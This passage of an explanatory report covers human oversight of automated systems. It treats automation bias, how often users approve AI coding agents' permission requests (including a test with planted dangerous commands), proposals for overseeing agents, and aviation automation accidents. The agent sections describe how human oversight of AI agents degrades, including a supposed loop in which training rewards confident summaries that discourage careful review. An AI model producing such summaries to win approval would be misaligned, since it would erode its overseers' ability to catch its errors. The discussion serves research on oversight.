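People can also make the opposite mistake, called algorithm aversion. After seeing an algorithm err, they may disregard it even when it is more accurate than they are. People who overrate their own judgement will also reject good advice. De-Arteaga and colleagues observe that researchers have mostly found automation bias in diagnosis, where someone could in principle establish the answer now, and algorithm aversion in forecasts of what people will do. The judges' many overrides fit the second pattern. In the formula, automation bias lowers *c* and algorithm aversion raises *s*, so telling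 staff to trust the machine less may correct automation bias but make algorithm aversion worse.

### Attention when errors are rare

Somebody who has approved fifty harmless requests in a row has little reason to expect the next one to be dangerous. Reading it carefully takes effort and almost never changes the decision.

The best figures come from a study of Claude Code, an AI agent made by the AI company Anthropic. It carries out multi-step tasks by writing and running computer code and using other software tools, and it can ask its user for permission before each action. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a study in which 1,053 paid professional testers used it in a practice environment. Once in each session, the researchers replaced the text of a permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal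 rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% among testers who had already answered 50 or more requests.

Anthropic had an interest in the result, since it published the study to justify replacing most of these requests with an automatic check. The testers were not working on their own projects and had less to lose than an ordinary user. The fall from 17% to 5% may have several causes. Fifty requests can tire people as well as reassure them, and testers who got through that many may have clicked faster from the start. To isolate the effect of rarity, researchers would have to plant dangerous commands often in some sessions and rarely in others.

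Even so, 17% is very low for a clearly dangerous command near the start of a session. People don't always step in when the hazard is physical, either. The Straits Times' *Why it's hard for humans to have the final say over AI* mentions an experiment at Volvo Cars in which almost 30% of people let a partly self-driving car run into an object on the road.

### Seeing the machine's answer first

Anchoring is the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees. An overseer who reads the machine's conclusion before the evidence may look mainly for reasons to agree with that conclusion.

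In simulated consultations with Spanish family doctors, seeing a wrong suggestion raised the share of wrong diagnoses that matched it by about 17 percentage points, although this difference could be due to chance. The obvious remedy is to have people write down their own answer first. In the trial that tested both orders with American physicians, those who answered first scored slightly lower than those who saw the model's opinion first. This isn't evidence against anchoring, because the model alone did better than either group, so staying close to its answer usually helped. Answering first protects people mainly when the model is wrong, and an average over all cases can hide that benefit.

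People may also follow a recommendation without believing it. Albright, in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, used a natural experiment in which bail judges received recommendations in some cases and not in others. Lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions by 30% to 40% in borderline cases. She argues that the results are consistent with recommendations changing the negative consequences judges face for certain decisions. For example, if a released defendant commits a crime, the judge can defend the release more easily if the recommendation supported it.

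Elections seem to affect judges in a similar way. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that just before a vote, judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants. The judges' behaviour returned to normal soon afterwards, and misconduct hardly changed. Some earlier experiments found that people who must account for their decisions show less automation bias. But public scrutiny of this kind apparently gives judges a reason to be cautious without helping them be accurate. Asking judges to form an opinion first wouldn't solve that problem, because they may already have one and be afraid to act on it.

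### Too little time

In their second experiment, Shaw and Nave gave about half of 485 participants only 30 seconds for each puzzle. On puzzles without the chatbot, accuracy was 32.6% with the time limit and 46.9% without it. Among people who consulted the chatbot at least twice, accuracy on the puzzles where it was set to give wrong answers was 12.1% with the time limit and 20.4% without it.

The time limit did not make people more likely to accept bad advice. They followed 72.3% of the chatbot's wrong answers with the limit and 74.6% without it. They solved fewer puzzles under the limit, partly because running out of time counted as a wrong answer. Other studies have linked time pressure to excessive reliance on machines, so the effect may depend on the task. When the chatbot was right, its regular users scored 71.3% even with the time limit. A hurried person therefore has the most to gain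 from a reliable assistant, but will do very badly with an unreliable one.

Outside the laboratory, institutions decide how much time reviewers get. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, asked experts in psychology and computer science to check an AI system's marking of 82 exam answers in 20 minutes, less than 15 seconds per answer. Many tried to check everything and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to work out what the AI was bad at, or to concentrate on borderline marks. These strategies are sensible when time is short, but they leave the AI's other marks unchecked.

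The same paper sets out four conditions for an effective overseer, taken from earlier work by Sterz and colleagues. The person needs the power to intervene, which is all that a "reject" button provides, as well as enough knowledge to recognise a problem, control over their own actions (which a very tired person may lack) and the motivation to do the job properly.

### Approving an agent's actions

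People who oversee AI agents face these difficulties together. A radiologist reviews one finished reading at a time, but the user of a coding agent may get dozens or hundreds of permission requests a day, usually in the middle of other work. According to Anthropic, users approve 97% of Claude Code's requests.

A high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless. If 99% of requests are harmless, a perfect reviewer would approve 99% of them. The planted commands are better evidence, because the right answer was known and most people got it wrong.

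Users reject far more of the agent's plans, turning down 39% of those it presents for approval. Plans come up less often and describe the work in terms the user cares about, so people may read them more carefully. But many users who reject a plan probably just want the work done differently, which doesn't show that they would spot a dangerous plan.

Many users have also reduced the number of permission requests they see. By June 2026, almost half of the active users of the command-line version had written a rule that approves certain commands in advance, and nearly all of these users had at least one rule so broad that it allowed practically anything. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission requests switched off.

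This shift grows with experience. In an earlier Anthropic study, from February 2026, new users let the agent approve all its own actions in about 20% of sessions, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. *Measuring agent autonomy*, jc-aiwiki's summary of that study, puts the figure at over 40% for people with 750 or more sessions. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more, with the rate rising from 5% to about 9%. CFA UK's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice (update from Anthropic)* reports that people tend to stop reviewing each action and intervene only when needed, which moves them from being "in the loop" to being "on the loop".

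Some of the extra interruptions may replace refusals, because users who have switched off approval requests can object only by interrupting. The increase could also mean that experienced users watch more intelligently. The figures don't show what share of the agent's mistakes experienced or newer users caught.

Whether it is worth asking for permission depends on how much harm a mistake would do. Suppose that 100 of every 100,000 requests are dangerous, and that users refuse 13.6% of those, as in Anthropic's test, and needlessly refuse 3% of the rest. If each request takes five seconds to read and each needless refusal wastes a minute, reading takes 139 hours and the refusals waste another 50. The users stop about 14 dangerous commands, which is roughly 14 hours of work for each one. That is far too much work to protect a temporary file, but well worth it if the command would have erased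 a company's customer records. It is therefore better to ask seldom, and only about actions that could do serious harm. Users might also read the requests more carefully if there were fewer of them.

### Does the design of agents weaken their overseers?

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that the problem is how companies build and deploy agents. Users have to supervise the agent while doing their own work. The agent produces plans, explanations and results faster than anyone can read them, and the interface shows information that fits the agent's process rather than what a person needs to judge it. The authors also write that "oversight degrades the overseer", because the more the agent does, the less practice users get at the underlying work and the less able they become to judge it.

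They also describe a possible feedback loop. Developers often treat users' approvals as a sign of success when they train and evaluate models. If tired users approve whatever comes with a confident, easily skimmed summary, training may favour such summaries, which make careful review less likely.

The claim that attention declines during a long session fits Anthropic's figures. The evidence for a lasting loss of ability to oversee agents is weaker, and some of it is self-reported by users. The feedback loop is plausible, but the paper includes no measurement of it.

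Their remedies address most of the mechanisms above:

- Users record their own view before they see the agent's recommendation, or answer a question such as what evidence would change their mind.
- The agent asks for approval only when a decision needs human judgement, presents related actions together, and leaves routine checks to software.
- Employers provide breaks, rotate people between tasks, and have them regularly do the work without AI.
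- The reviewer is someone who knows the subject, doesn't gain from approving the output, and has no target for the volume of work approved.
- Employers track how long reviews take and how often people disagree with the agent, and plant known errors to see whether reviewers catch them.

The paper tests none of these. It acknowledges that people may dislike systems that make them think harder, and that monitoring reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance that managers could misuse. Grouping actions together also has a weakness, because experienced developers sometimes treat an agent's plan as a reliable account of what it will do.

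Mitchell and colleagues also answer some objections. One is that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise as they happen, and that agents are changing faster than people can adjust. Another objection is that better-behaved systems will make oversight unnecessary. They reply that nobody has demonstrated such systems. This reply is inadequate, because an ordinary reviewer can make even an imperfect system's results worse; in the table of invented figures, 99% was enough. A better reply is that some errors do far more harm than others, and that careful review of those few can still be worthwhile.

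Planted errors seem the most useful of the proposals, because they measure *c* directly. A system that is 99% accurate makes only about ten errors in 1,000 cases, so catching two or five of them is weak evidence of how good a reviewer is. A hundred planted errors would give a usable estimate, and checking a sample of overrides would show how often the reviewer reverses correct decisions. Planting errors would also make errors more common, so reviewers might be more alert during the test than usual. An employer could deal with that by planting errors permanently.

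## How do pilots and autopilots share the work, and has it made flying safer?

Pilots have to check a machine's work, as the bail judges and the testers of coding agents did, but several systems also monitor the flight and warn the pilots. In one kind of emergency, the pilots must follow the machine's instructions instead of the air traffic controller's. On an ordinary flight, people make most of the decisions and automation does most of the steering. Jets with more automation have fewer fatal accidents. Automation is probably part of the reason, but training, engines and air traffic control also improved over the same decades.

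### What the automation does

An autopilot works by feedback. It measures the aircraft's height, for example, compares it with the height the pilots have selected, and moves the control surfaces to reduce the difference. In simplified form,

climb rate = *k* × (selected height − measured height).

If *k* is 5 per minute and the aircraft is 100 feet too low, the autopilot aims for a climb of 500 feet per minute. At 50 feet too low it aims for 250, so the aircraft levels off smoothly. (Real autopilots use more terms and cap the climb rate.) The same method can hold the nose at a certain angle, keep a heading or follow a path. But the calculation doesn't check whether the selected height is safe, so if the pilots select one below the top of the next mountain, the autopilot will still fly to it.

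The flight-management computer stores the route and sends the autopilot its next targets, while the autothrottle adjusts engine power to hold a speed. On many newer jets, envelope protection limits what the pilots can command. If a pilot pulls back too hard, the computers stop the nose from rising so far that the wings would lose lift. For an automatic landing, the autopilot follows radio beams sent from the runway until the plane touches down. Regulators allow this only with suitable runways, equipment and crews, and within limits on conditions such as crosswind.

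A typical airline flight divides the work like this:

| Stage | What people decide | What automation does |
|---|---|---|
| Before departure | The captain accepts the aircraft, fuel and weather; the pilots enter and check the route | Calculates the path and the fuel it will need |
| Take-off | A pilot steers and lifts off; the captain decides whether to abandon the take-off | Holds engine power |
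| Climb and cruise | Controllers assign heights and routes; pilots select them, or ask for a way round a storm | Steers and controls speed |
| Descent and approach | Controllers put the arrivals in order; pilots lower the flaps and wheels | Follows the path down |
| Landing | Pilots decide whether to land or climb away and try again | Can land the aircraft, mainly in fog; pilots usually land by hand |

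The autopilot may steer for all but a few minutes of such a flight, but it doesn't choose the destination, the height or whether to land. Parasuraman and colleagues distinguished four functions, and the autopilot mainly performs the last one, carrying out an action. The eye-screening software left that function to the staff.

### Überlingen

Unlike the autopilot, the collision-avoidance system is meant for when the human plan to keep aircraft apart has failed. On 1 July 2002, two crews gave its instructions different priorities, and their aircraft collided, killing 71 people.

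The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) reconstructs the accident in *Tupolev TU154M and Boeing 757-200*. A Bashkirian Airlines Tupolev was taking 60 passengers from Moscow to Barcelona, and a DHL Boeing 757 was carrying cargo to Brussels. Late that evening they were approaching each other at right angles near the German town of Überlingen, both at 36,000 feet.

One controller in Zurich was responsible for both aircraft. He was also guiding a delayed airliner towards a nearby airport on another radar screen about three metres away, so he kept moving between the two screens. Maintenance work had disabled the main telephone system and the visual conflict warning on his radar. A controller in Karlsruhe saw a warning on his display and tried three times to call him, but couldn't get through.

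Both aircraft carried the Traffic Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which works independently of the ground. It exchanges radio signals with nearby aircraft to find their distance, height and closing speed, and from these it calculates how long it will be until they are closest. Above 20,000 feet, it alerts the crew when 48 seconds remain. At 35 seconds it issues a *resolution advisory*, an instruction to climb or descend. The systems on the two aircraft coordinate, so one crew hears "climb" and the other "descend". Each crew should be climbing or descending at 1,500 feet per minute within five seconds. If both comply, they will be roughly 1,500 feet apart in height after half a minute.

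The German accident report's appendices, which open with *Reconstruction of flightpath of B757-200 and TU154M according to radardata*, give the timing:

| Seconds before the collision | Event |
|---|---|
| 50 | TCAS alerts both crews to the other aircraft |
| 43 | The controller instructs the Tupolev to descend to 35,000 feet |
| 38 | The Tupolev begins to descend |
| 36 | TCAS advises the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend; both descend |
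| 29 | The controller repeats his instruction |
| 22 | TCAS advises the Boeing to descend faster |
| 13 | The Boeing's crew reports its descent, but the controller is busy with the other airliner |
| 8 | TCAS advises the Tupolev to climb faster |
| 0 | The aircraft collide at 34,890 feet |

In the Tupolev's cockpit the copilot objected that the system was saying "climb". The reply was that the controller was guiding them down.

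The Tupolev's manual described the controller's instructions as the most important protection and TCAS as an additional instrument. The Boeing operator's manual required crews to follow the advisory. According to FlightGlobal, both pilots were following their own countries' procedures, and neither broke the international standard, which left the choice to the captain's "best judgement". Training objectives from 1997, which ICAO (2002), the United Nations' aviation agency, later recirculated, were clearer. They stated that a pilot who receives conflicting instructions should follow the advisory, but this principle was not yet in every manual.

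Either rule would probably have prevented this collision if both crews had followed it. If both had ignored TCAS, the Boeing would have stayed at 36,000 feet and the Tupolev would have passed about 1,100 feet below. If both had obeyed it, the aircraft would have moved apart. Instead, both aircraft descended, because the Tupolev crew followed the controller while the Boeing crew followed TCAS.

Russia disputed part of the German account. It argued that its crew couldn't obey the advisory because the Tupolev was already at 35,500 feet and the controller had reported traffic above it. He had also said the Boeing was to the right of the Tupolev when it was on the left. This may explain why the crew didn't switch to a climb later, but it doesn't explain the first few seconds, because the advisory to climb came only two seconds after the descent began and about sixteen seconds before the controller's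 report. Bahrain, where the DHL flight had started, wanted the report to put more weight on the management that had left one controller alone during maintenance work.

### The rule that followed

ICAO had a second reason to act. In January 2001 a Japanese controller confused two flight numbers and told a climbing Boeing 747 to descend. Its crew obeyed, although their collision avoidance system advised them to climb, while the other aircraft descended on the advice of its own system. The pilots saw each other in time to avoid a collision, but the final manoeuvre seriously injured nine people. ICAO's *Airborne Collision Avoidance System II (ACAS II)* (2003) explains that a controller may accidentally contradict an advisory because they don't know about it.

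Under the revised text in ICAO's *Procedures for Air Navigation Services — Aircraft Operations* (2003), pilots must follow the advisory even if it conflicts with the controller's instruction, and must never manoeuvre in the opposite direction. They must also inform the controller as soon as they can. A separate procedure bars the controller from trying to change the aircraft's path until the crew reports that it is returning to its clearance.

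The text also gives warnings of a stall, dangerous wind or approaching ground precedence over TCAS. Pilots may depart from a TCAS advisory if following it would endanger the aircraft, and the clause about their full authority remains. TCAS's priority is therefore narrow. It lasts perhaps a minute, covers only climbing and descending, and applies where the controller may lack the relevant information and the crews have no time to discuss what to do.

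Crews don't always follow the rule. Learmount, a journalist at FlightGlobal, describes a later case in which a Boeing 767's crew followed a controller's instruction to climb, against the collision-avoidance system's advisory to descend. The other aircraft was climbing on its own advisory, and the two missed each other by 400 feet vertically and half a kilometre horizontally. Engineers also changed the system. A version published in 2008 reverses its advisories in more situations, which helps when two aircraft are both climbing or both descending.

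### Machines that take the controls

TCAS, as the Überlingen crews used it, needed a pilot who could respond. A fighter pilot in a tight turn may be unconscious, because the forces can drain blood from the brain. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System on F-16 fighters therefore pulls the aircraft up by itself when the aircraft is about to hit the ground. Defence Blog reports that the pilot doesn't have to do anything but can override the system.

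The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 12 pilots and 11 aircraft since September 2014. *Saving the Good Guys with Auto GCAS Technology*, a page from the manufacturer, Lockheed Martin, counts 13 pilots and 12 aircraft. The laboratory also attributes 75% of F-16 deaths to ground collisions and says the system can prevent 98% of these collisions. If both figures are right, it could prevent about 74% of F-16 deaths.

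These counts come from the system's developers and maker, but a single save can be good evidence. *Testers at Edwards meet with Auto GCAS survivor* (Thuloweit) describes a trainee who lost consciousness in an F-16 and couldn't pull it up himself, but survived because the system did.

Such a system could also be a nuisance or a danger if it intervened when a pilot was flying low on purpose. Air Combat Command, which runs the US Air Force's fighter units, says the system should be designed to activate only when necessary to prevent a collision.

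Garmin's Autoland gives small aircraft a wider version of this help. If the pilot can no longer fly, it selects an airport, flies there and lands. It was first used in a real emergency on 20 December 2025, when a twin-engine King Air landed near Denver with two pilots and no passengers aboard. ABC News' *Small plane lands itself safely with Autoland system* (2025) reported the FAA's statement that the pilot had lost contact with controllers and the system had activated.

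AIN's *King Air B200 Lands Safely after Garmin Emergency Autoland Activation* (2025) reports that neither pilot was incapacitated, although the aircraft's automated messages reported incapacitation. A pressurisation problem had triggered the emergency descent. According to the operator, quoted in AVweb's *Garmin Autoland Activation Was Crew Decision*, the pilots then deliberately let the system keep control as a "conservative judgment".

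The landing therefore shows that the system can bring an aircraft down safely in a real emergency when pilots are on the loop and able to watch it work. According to King Air Magazine, more than 1,700 aircraft have the equipment, so better evidence may follow.

### How safe is flying now?

The International Air Transport Association (IATA), the airlines' trade body, counted 51 accidents in 38.7 million flights in 2025, or 1.32 per million (IATA, 2026). The count includes accidents that seriously damaged the aircraft as well as those that killed people. Eight accidents were fatal, and 394 people on board died, compared with 244 in 2024. Two crashes, Air India 171 and PSA Airlines 5342, caused more than three-quarters of the deaths.

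A single accident can change a year's total so much that longer periods are more informative. The fatal accident rate fell by about 37%, from one for every 3.5 million flights between 2012 and 2016 to one for every 5.6 million between 2021 and 2025.

The best figures on automation come from a manufacturer. Airbus' *A Statistical Analysis of Commercial Aviation Accidents* (2026) sorts larger Western-built jets, and a few others, into four generations by their cockpit technology:

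| Generation | In service from | Main addition | Fatal accidents per million flights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1952 | Early autopilots | 2.45 (around 1981) |
| 2 | 1964 | More capable autopilots and autothrottles | 1.11 (around 2008) |
| 3 | 1980 | Electronic displays, flight-management computers, ground warnings | 0.14 (2025) |
| 4 | 1988 | Fly-by-wire with envelope protection | 0.04 (2025) |

Each rate is a ten-year average, and the first two series stop when few of those aircraft were still flying. In a fly-by-wire aircraft, the pilot's controls send electrical signals to computers, which move the control surfaces. This makes envelope protection possible.

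The figure for the fourth generation leaves out Air India 171, a Boeing 787, because investigators had not yet established the cause. These aircraft probably made well over 100 million flights in the decade, so including the accident would add less than 0.01 to the rate.

### How much of the improvement is due to automation?

From first-generation to fourth-generation jets, the rate fell by a factor of about sixty. That comparison is mostly useless for judging automation, because it sets flights in the 1970s against flights today. Over that period, engines became more reliable, radar covered more of the sky, and airlines began to learn systematically from reported incidents. Airbus itself credits regulation, training and safety culture as well as technology. In the 1980s, for instance, when third-generation jets entered service, airlines also widely adopted crew resource management, which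 trains crews to communicate and to challenge one another's mistakes.

Comparing third- and fourth-generation aircraft is fairer, since both averages cover the same ten years and the aircraft share many airports and controllers. The third generation still has 3.5 times as many fatal accidents per flight. Third-generation aircraft made about 14 million flights in 2025. If the aircraft alone caused the gap, replacing them with fourth-generation aircraft would prevent one or two fatal accidents a year.

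But different airlines fly the different generations of jet, and differences between airlines could be large enough to produce much of the gap in accident rates between generations. In 2025, IATA's members had 0.72 accidents per million flights and other airlines had 3.09, more than four times the rate. This measure differs from Airbus's, and IATA's members may also own newer jets, so neither comparison isolates the cause of the gap it finds.

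Comparing kinds of accident is a sharper test of whether envelope protection has made flying safer. Better maintenance or training should reduce most kinds, whereas envelope protection should mainly prevent pilots from losing control in the air. Airbus reports that fatal loss-of-control accidents were 91% less frequent in the fourth generation of jets than in the third, while fatal accidents in which the aircraft ran off the runway were 60% less frequent.

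Suppose general improvements explain the whole 60% fall and reduced loss-of-control accidents equally. That would leave 40% of those accidents, but only 9% remain, so something specific to loss of control would have removed more than three-quarters of that 40%. This calculation is rough because Airbus also credits new technology with part of the fall in runway accidents, and because its figures by accident type average over each generation's whole history, so the third generation's include earlier, more dangerous years. Even so, the larger fall is in loss-of-control accidents, which envelope protection should reduce. Airbus' *Accident Rates* reports that the fourth generation had no fatal loss-of-control accident in the last decade.

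Airbus has an interest in this conclusion, because its aircraft made 79% of the fourth generation's flights in 2025. Airbus also classes the Boeing 737 MAX as third-generation, so the two crashes in which that aircraft's automation played a part count against the older technology. Otherwise, the rates include accidents to which automation contributed, such as Air France 447 in 2009, so they reflect automation's harms as well as its benefits.

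The evidence is strongest for equipment that warns pilots or limits what they can do. Fatal crashes of controllable aircraft into the ground were 87% less frequent in the third generation of airliners than in the second, and ground warnings and better navigation displays plausibly explain part of the drop. It is harder to tell how many accidents the ordinary autopilot prevents, for example by leaving pilots less tired, because there is no comparable group of modern airliners that fly without one.

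### Flying with one pilot fewer

If automation makes two pilots safer, an airline may wonder whether automation could replace one of them. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) studied two possibilities. In extended minimum-crew operations, one pilot would fly alone during the cruise while the other rested. In single-pilot operations, the aircraft would have only one pilot for the whole flight.

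EASA's stated reasons for looking into it were advancing technology, possible gains in safety and efficiency, and the industry's needs. Airlines could save money because they carry extra pilots on long flights so that the crew can take turns resting. Airbus also forecasts that airlines will need 633,000 new pilots between 2025 and 2044.

The risk assessment is Rutten, Zon and Roelen's *eMCO-SiPO D-9 Final report on risk assessments for eMCOs and SiPOs* (2025), which Dutch and German aerospace centres wrote for EASA. AIN's *EASA Pauses Its Single-pilot Operations Research* (2025) quotes its conclusion that, with current cockpits, equivalent safety "cannot be sufficiently demonstrated". According to AVweb's *EASA Pulls Back On Single-Pilot Ops*, EASA wants cockpits that can manage workload, monitor the pilot's health, detect security threats and provide automatic backups before reconsidering.

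The pilots' unions welcomed this. The international pilots' federation, IFALPA, argues that a lone pilot may be overworked, exhausted or ill, and has nobody to catch a mistake before it becomes serious. It wants automation to give two pilots added protection and says it can't make up for a missing one. Unions also want to protect jobs, but the risks are still real. AFM.aero's *European Regulator Halts Single-Pilot Certification Efforts Amid Safety and Technology Concerns* (2025) attributes the pause to union opposition and technical concerns, and expects Airbus to continue its research. EASA had already said in January 2025, before the final report, that cockpits would have to change.

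"Cannot be demonstrated" means that the standard is very hard to meet, not that researchers found single-pilot flights to be more dangerous. If *n* flights pass without a fatal accident, the true rate could still plausibly be as high as about 3/*n* (the upper end of a 95% interval). To rule out a rate worse than today's one in 5.6 million, airlines would need about 17 million single-pilot flights without a fatal accident, which is more than five months of the world's airline traffic. Regulators can't run that trial first, so they have to rely on analysis and simulators. It is reasonable to put the burden of proof on those who want to remove a pilot.

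Überlingen offers a little evidence for each side. The Boeing's first officer had left his seat to use the toilet, so the captain was alone at the controls when the advisory came, and he followed it correctly. The Tupolev had five people in the cockpit, and one of them pointed out the contradiction, but this made no difference. However, the Boeing's captain had one clear instruction. A complicated failure could be much harder for one person to handle, and a lone pilot who collapsed couldn't follow any instruction.

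Air taxis may raise the question sooner than airliners do, because some could carry passengers with no pilot aboard. The World Economic Forum's *When machines can make mid-flight decisions* (September 2026) describes an air taxi above a city that loses its planned route to a thunderstorm while its communications are failing and another aircraft is entering the same corridor. The onboard software, a remote operator or a controller might choose the new path. The article proposes that regulators decide in advance which choices the software may make alone, which need a person's confirmation, and which it may make in an emergency for people to review afterwards. The Überlingen collision suggests also setting an order of priority in case the software, operator or controller give conflicting instructions, and making sure everyone in the same airspace uses it.

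## What goes wrong when people must take over from automation?

Automation has probably helped make flying safer, but it has also led to accidents. Pilots who take over from it may have had little recent practice and may not know what the aircraft is doing, and they often have to solve a problem that the automation couldn't. Air France 447, Asiana 214 and the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes each went wrong in a different way. Some evidence suggests that automation erodes the skills of both pilots and doctors, but it is limited. Airlines now train pilots to take over when something fails, and experiments suggest that this training works best when the failure is a surprise.

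### The ironies of automation

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) set out the classic argument. Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, wrote mainly about industrial plants, with some examples from cockpits.

A designer who considers people unreliable will automate as much as possible. The operator is left with the tasks the designer couldn't work out how to automate, and also has to monitor the automation and take over if it fails.

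Operators usually take over when something has already gone wrong, so they need more skill with the controls than usual, but that skill fades without practice. An experienced operator moves a process to a new level smoothly, with few actions, while a novice overshoots in both directions. After months of only watching, an experienced operator may control the plant like a novice. This also makes the fault harder to diagnose, because when the readings swing, the operator can't tell whether the plant is faulty or the last correction was too large.

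Knowledge fades too, and people acquire it properly only by using it. The operators of the first automated plants had previously run them by hand. Bainbridge mentions a worry that these plants relied on old skills that the next generation would never acquire.

The operator also needs to know the current state of the process. People who ran plants by hand sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for it, but someone who must take over within seconds doesn't have time to do that.

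Watching the automation is no easier, since laboratory studies had found that even highly motivated people can't watch effectively for more than about half an hour if very little happens. An alarm can alert them to problems, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm breaks. Making operators write down the readings doesn't help much, because people can copy numbers without taking them in. And if a company installed a computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, checking those decisions one by one is what Bainbridge called "an impossible task" for the operator.

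Automation may still make the plant safer overall. But the operators of a system that fails once in ten years get almost no practice on the job at handling failures, so Bainbridge concluded that the most successful systems may need the most spending on training. Where a process is cheap and simple to stop, she preferred an automatic shutdown to a human takeover, but an aircraft can't be shut down in flight.

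One problem in a cockpit is a lack of *situational awareness*, which means knowing what the aircraft is doing, what that implies and what will happen next. A pilot can read the airspeed correctly and still not realise that the aircraft is about to stall. Another problem is *mode confusion*, a mistaken belief about which setting, or mode, the automation is in. For example, an autothrottle may hold a chosen speed in one mode but not control the speed in another.

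### Air France 447: a sudden handover

On 1 June 2009, an Air France Airbus A330 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris at 35,000 feet before it crashed into the ocean, killing all 228 people on board. French investigators reconstructed the flight in the BEA's *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012), using flight recorders recovered from the ocean 23 months after the crash.

The captain had gone to rest, leaving two copilots in the cockpit. Ice crystals then probably blocked the Pitot probes, tubes that measure airspeed from the pressure of the oncoming air. Because the speed readings no longer agreed, the autopilot and the automatic engine control disconnected. The flight controls also switched to a mode without the usual protection against stalling.

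A wing stalls when it meets the air at too steep an angle and loses much of its lift. To recover, the pilot has to lower the nose.

| Minutes and seconds after the autopilot disconnected | Event |
|---|---|
| 0:00 | One copilot takes the controls and raises the nose; the stall warning soon sounds twice, briefly |
| 0:11 | The other copilot says they have lost the speeds |
| 0:31 | The left-hand display shows the correct speed again |
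| 0:46 | The stall warning returns and sounds for 54 seconds; the copilot increases power and keeps raising the nose |
| 1:37 | The captain returns; the warning stops, although the aircraft is still stalled |
| 2:12 | The copilot lowers the nose, and the warning soon starts again |
| 4:23 | The aircraft hits the sea |

The aircraft climbed to about 38,000 feet, lost speed, stalled and fell at roughly 10,000 feet per minute. Neither copilot mentioned the stall warning.

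The stall warning's design may have added to the confusion. When the measured airspeed is below 60 knots, the computers treat readings of the wing's angle to the airflow as invalid, and the warning stops. So the warning can stop during a deep stall, and lowering the nose, the correct response, can set it off again.

The procedure for lost airspeed is mainly to keep the nose angle and engine power at safe settings. But no message on the displays clearly identified the problem, and neither copilot called for the procedure. The BEA found that other crews had also repeatedly failed to apply it, and that nobody had detected and corrected this pattern.

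The copilots had never trained in hand-flying at high altitude, so the one at the controls resembles Bainbridge's next generation of operators, who never learned the manual skills, more than her expert whose skills have faded from disuse. He had logged 368 hours in the previous six months, with 18 take-offs and 16 landings. If he flew by hand for four minutes each time, which is a guess, that comes to about two and a quarter hours, or 0.6% of his flying, all of it near the ground.

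Airline safety planners had assumed that a crew would first steady the aircraft, then identify the fault, then look up the procedure. On Air France 447, the crew failed to steady the aircraft, and its climbing and rolling made the fault harder to identify. Bainbridge had predicted that a plant operator's clumsy corrections could obscure the original problem in the same way.

### Asiana 214: a misunderstood mode

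On 6 July 2013, an Asiana Boeing 777 hit a seawall in front of the runway while landing at San Francisco, even though visibility was good and the automation was working as designed. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Crash of Asiana Airlines Flight 214* explains how this happened.

The aircraft was too high, so the pilot flying selected an autopilot mode called "flight level change" to descend faster. That mode flies towards the selected altitude, which was above the aircraft, so the aircraft began to climb. The pilot disconnected the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers back to idle. This put the autothrottle into its HOLD mode, in which it doesn't control speed. Neither the two pilots at the controls nor a third who was observing noticed the change.

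At 500 feet, the aircraft was at the correct speed of 137 knots, but it was slowing fast, its engines were idling, and it was descending at 1,200 feet per minute instead of about 700. The crew should have abandoned the landing then. They became aware of the low speed at about 200 feet but didn't try to climb away until they were below 100 feet, which was too late. Three of the 291 passengers died.

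According to the NTSB's *Descent Below Visual Glidepath and Impact With Seawall, Asiana Airlines Flight 214* (2014), the pilot had a "faulty mental model" of the automation. The automation's actual logic was hard to keep in mind. Each pilot had a switch for a flight director, which displays steering guidance. If both switches had been off at the same moment, the autothrottle would have changed mode and held 137 knots, but the crew turned them off at different times, so the mode did not change.

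Mode confusion explains why the engines stayed at idle, but not why three pilots were so slow to notice the falling airspeed, which was displayed throughout. The NTSB attributes the poor monitoring to expectation, workload, fatigue and reliance on automation. It lists the crew's handling of the descent first among the causes. The contributing factors it lists include the complexity of the automation, which Boeing's documents and Asiana's training described inadequately.

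That division of blame seems fair. An experienced crew ought to watch the airspeed during a landing, whatever they believe about the autothrottle. But on almost every earlier flight the automation would have controlled the speed, so checking it had rarely made a difference.

### The 737 MAX: automation working against the crew

The Boeing 737 MAX had software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). The FAA's *Technical Advisory Board on the Design Change to the B737 MAX* (2020) describes it as part of a system that improves the aircraft's handling at certain speeds and wing angles. MCAS could push the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail.

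MCAS originally relied on a single sensor for the angle at which the wing meets the air. If that sensor wrongly showed a steep angle, MCAS would push the nose down unnecessarily, and it could reset and do so again. The FAA (2022) lists both the single sensor and the repeated commands among the safety issues in its review of the aircraft.

Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea on 29 October 2018, 13 minutes after take-off, killing all 189 people on board. AirInsight reports that MCAS, an automated flight-control system, activated 26 times. The Indonesian investigators concluded that nobody had told the pilots how to respond quickly when the system malfunctioned, according to Euronews (2019).

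Another crew had similar trouble with the same aircraft the night before. Their captain switched off the automatic trim, which MCAS used to move the stabiliser, and the flight ended safely. But the crew did not fully report the defect, and the fault remained (KNKT, *Final Report B38M (PK-LQP) en route northeast of Jakarta Indonesia*, 2019). So a crew could overcome the fault without knowing that MCAS existed, but it was reckless to depend on every crew doing so.

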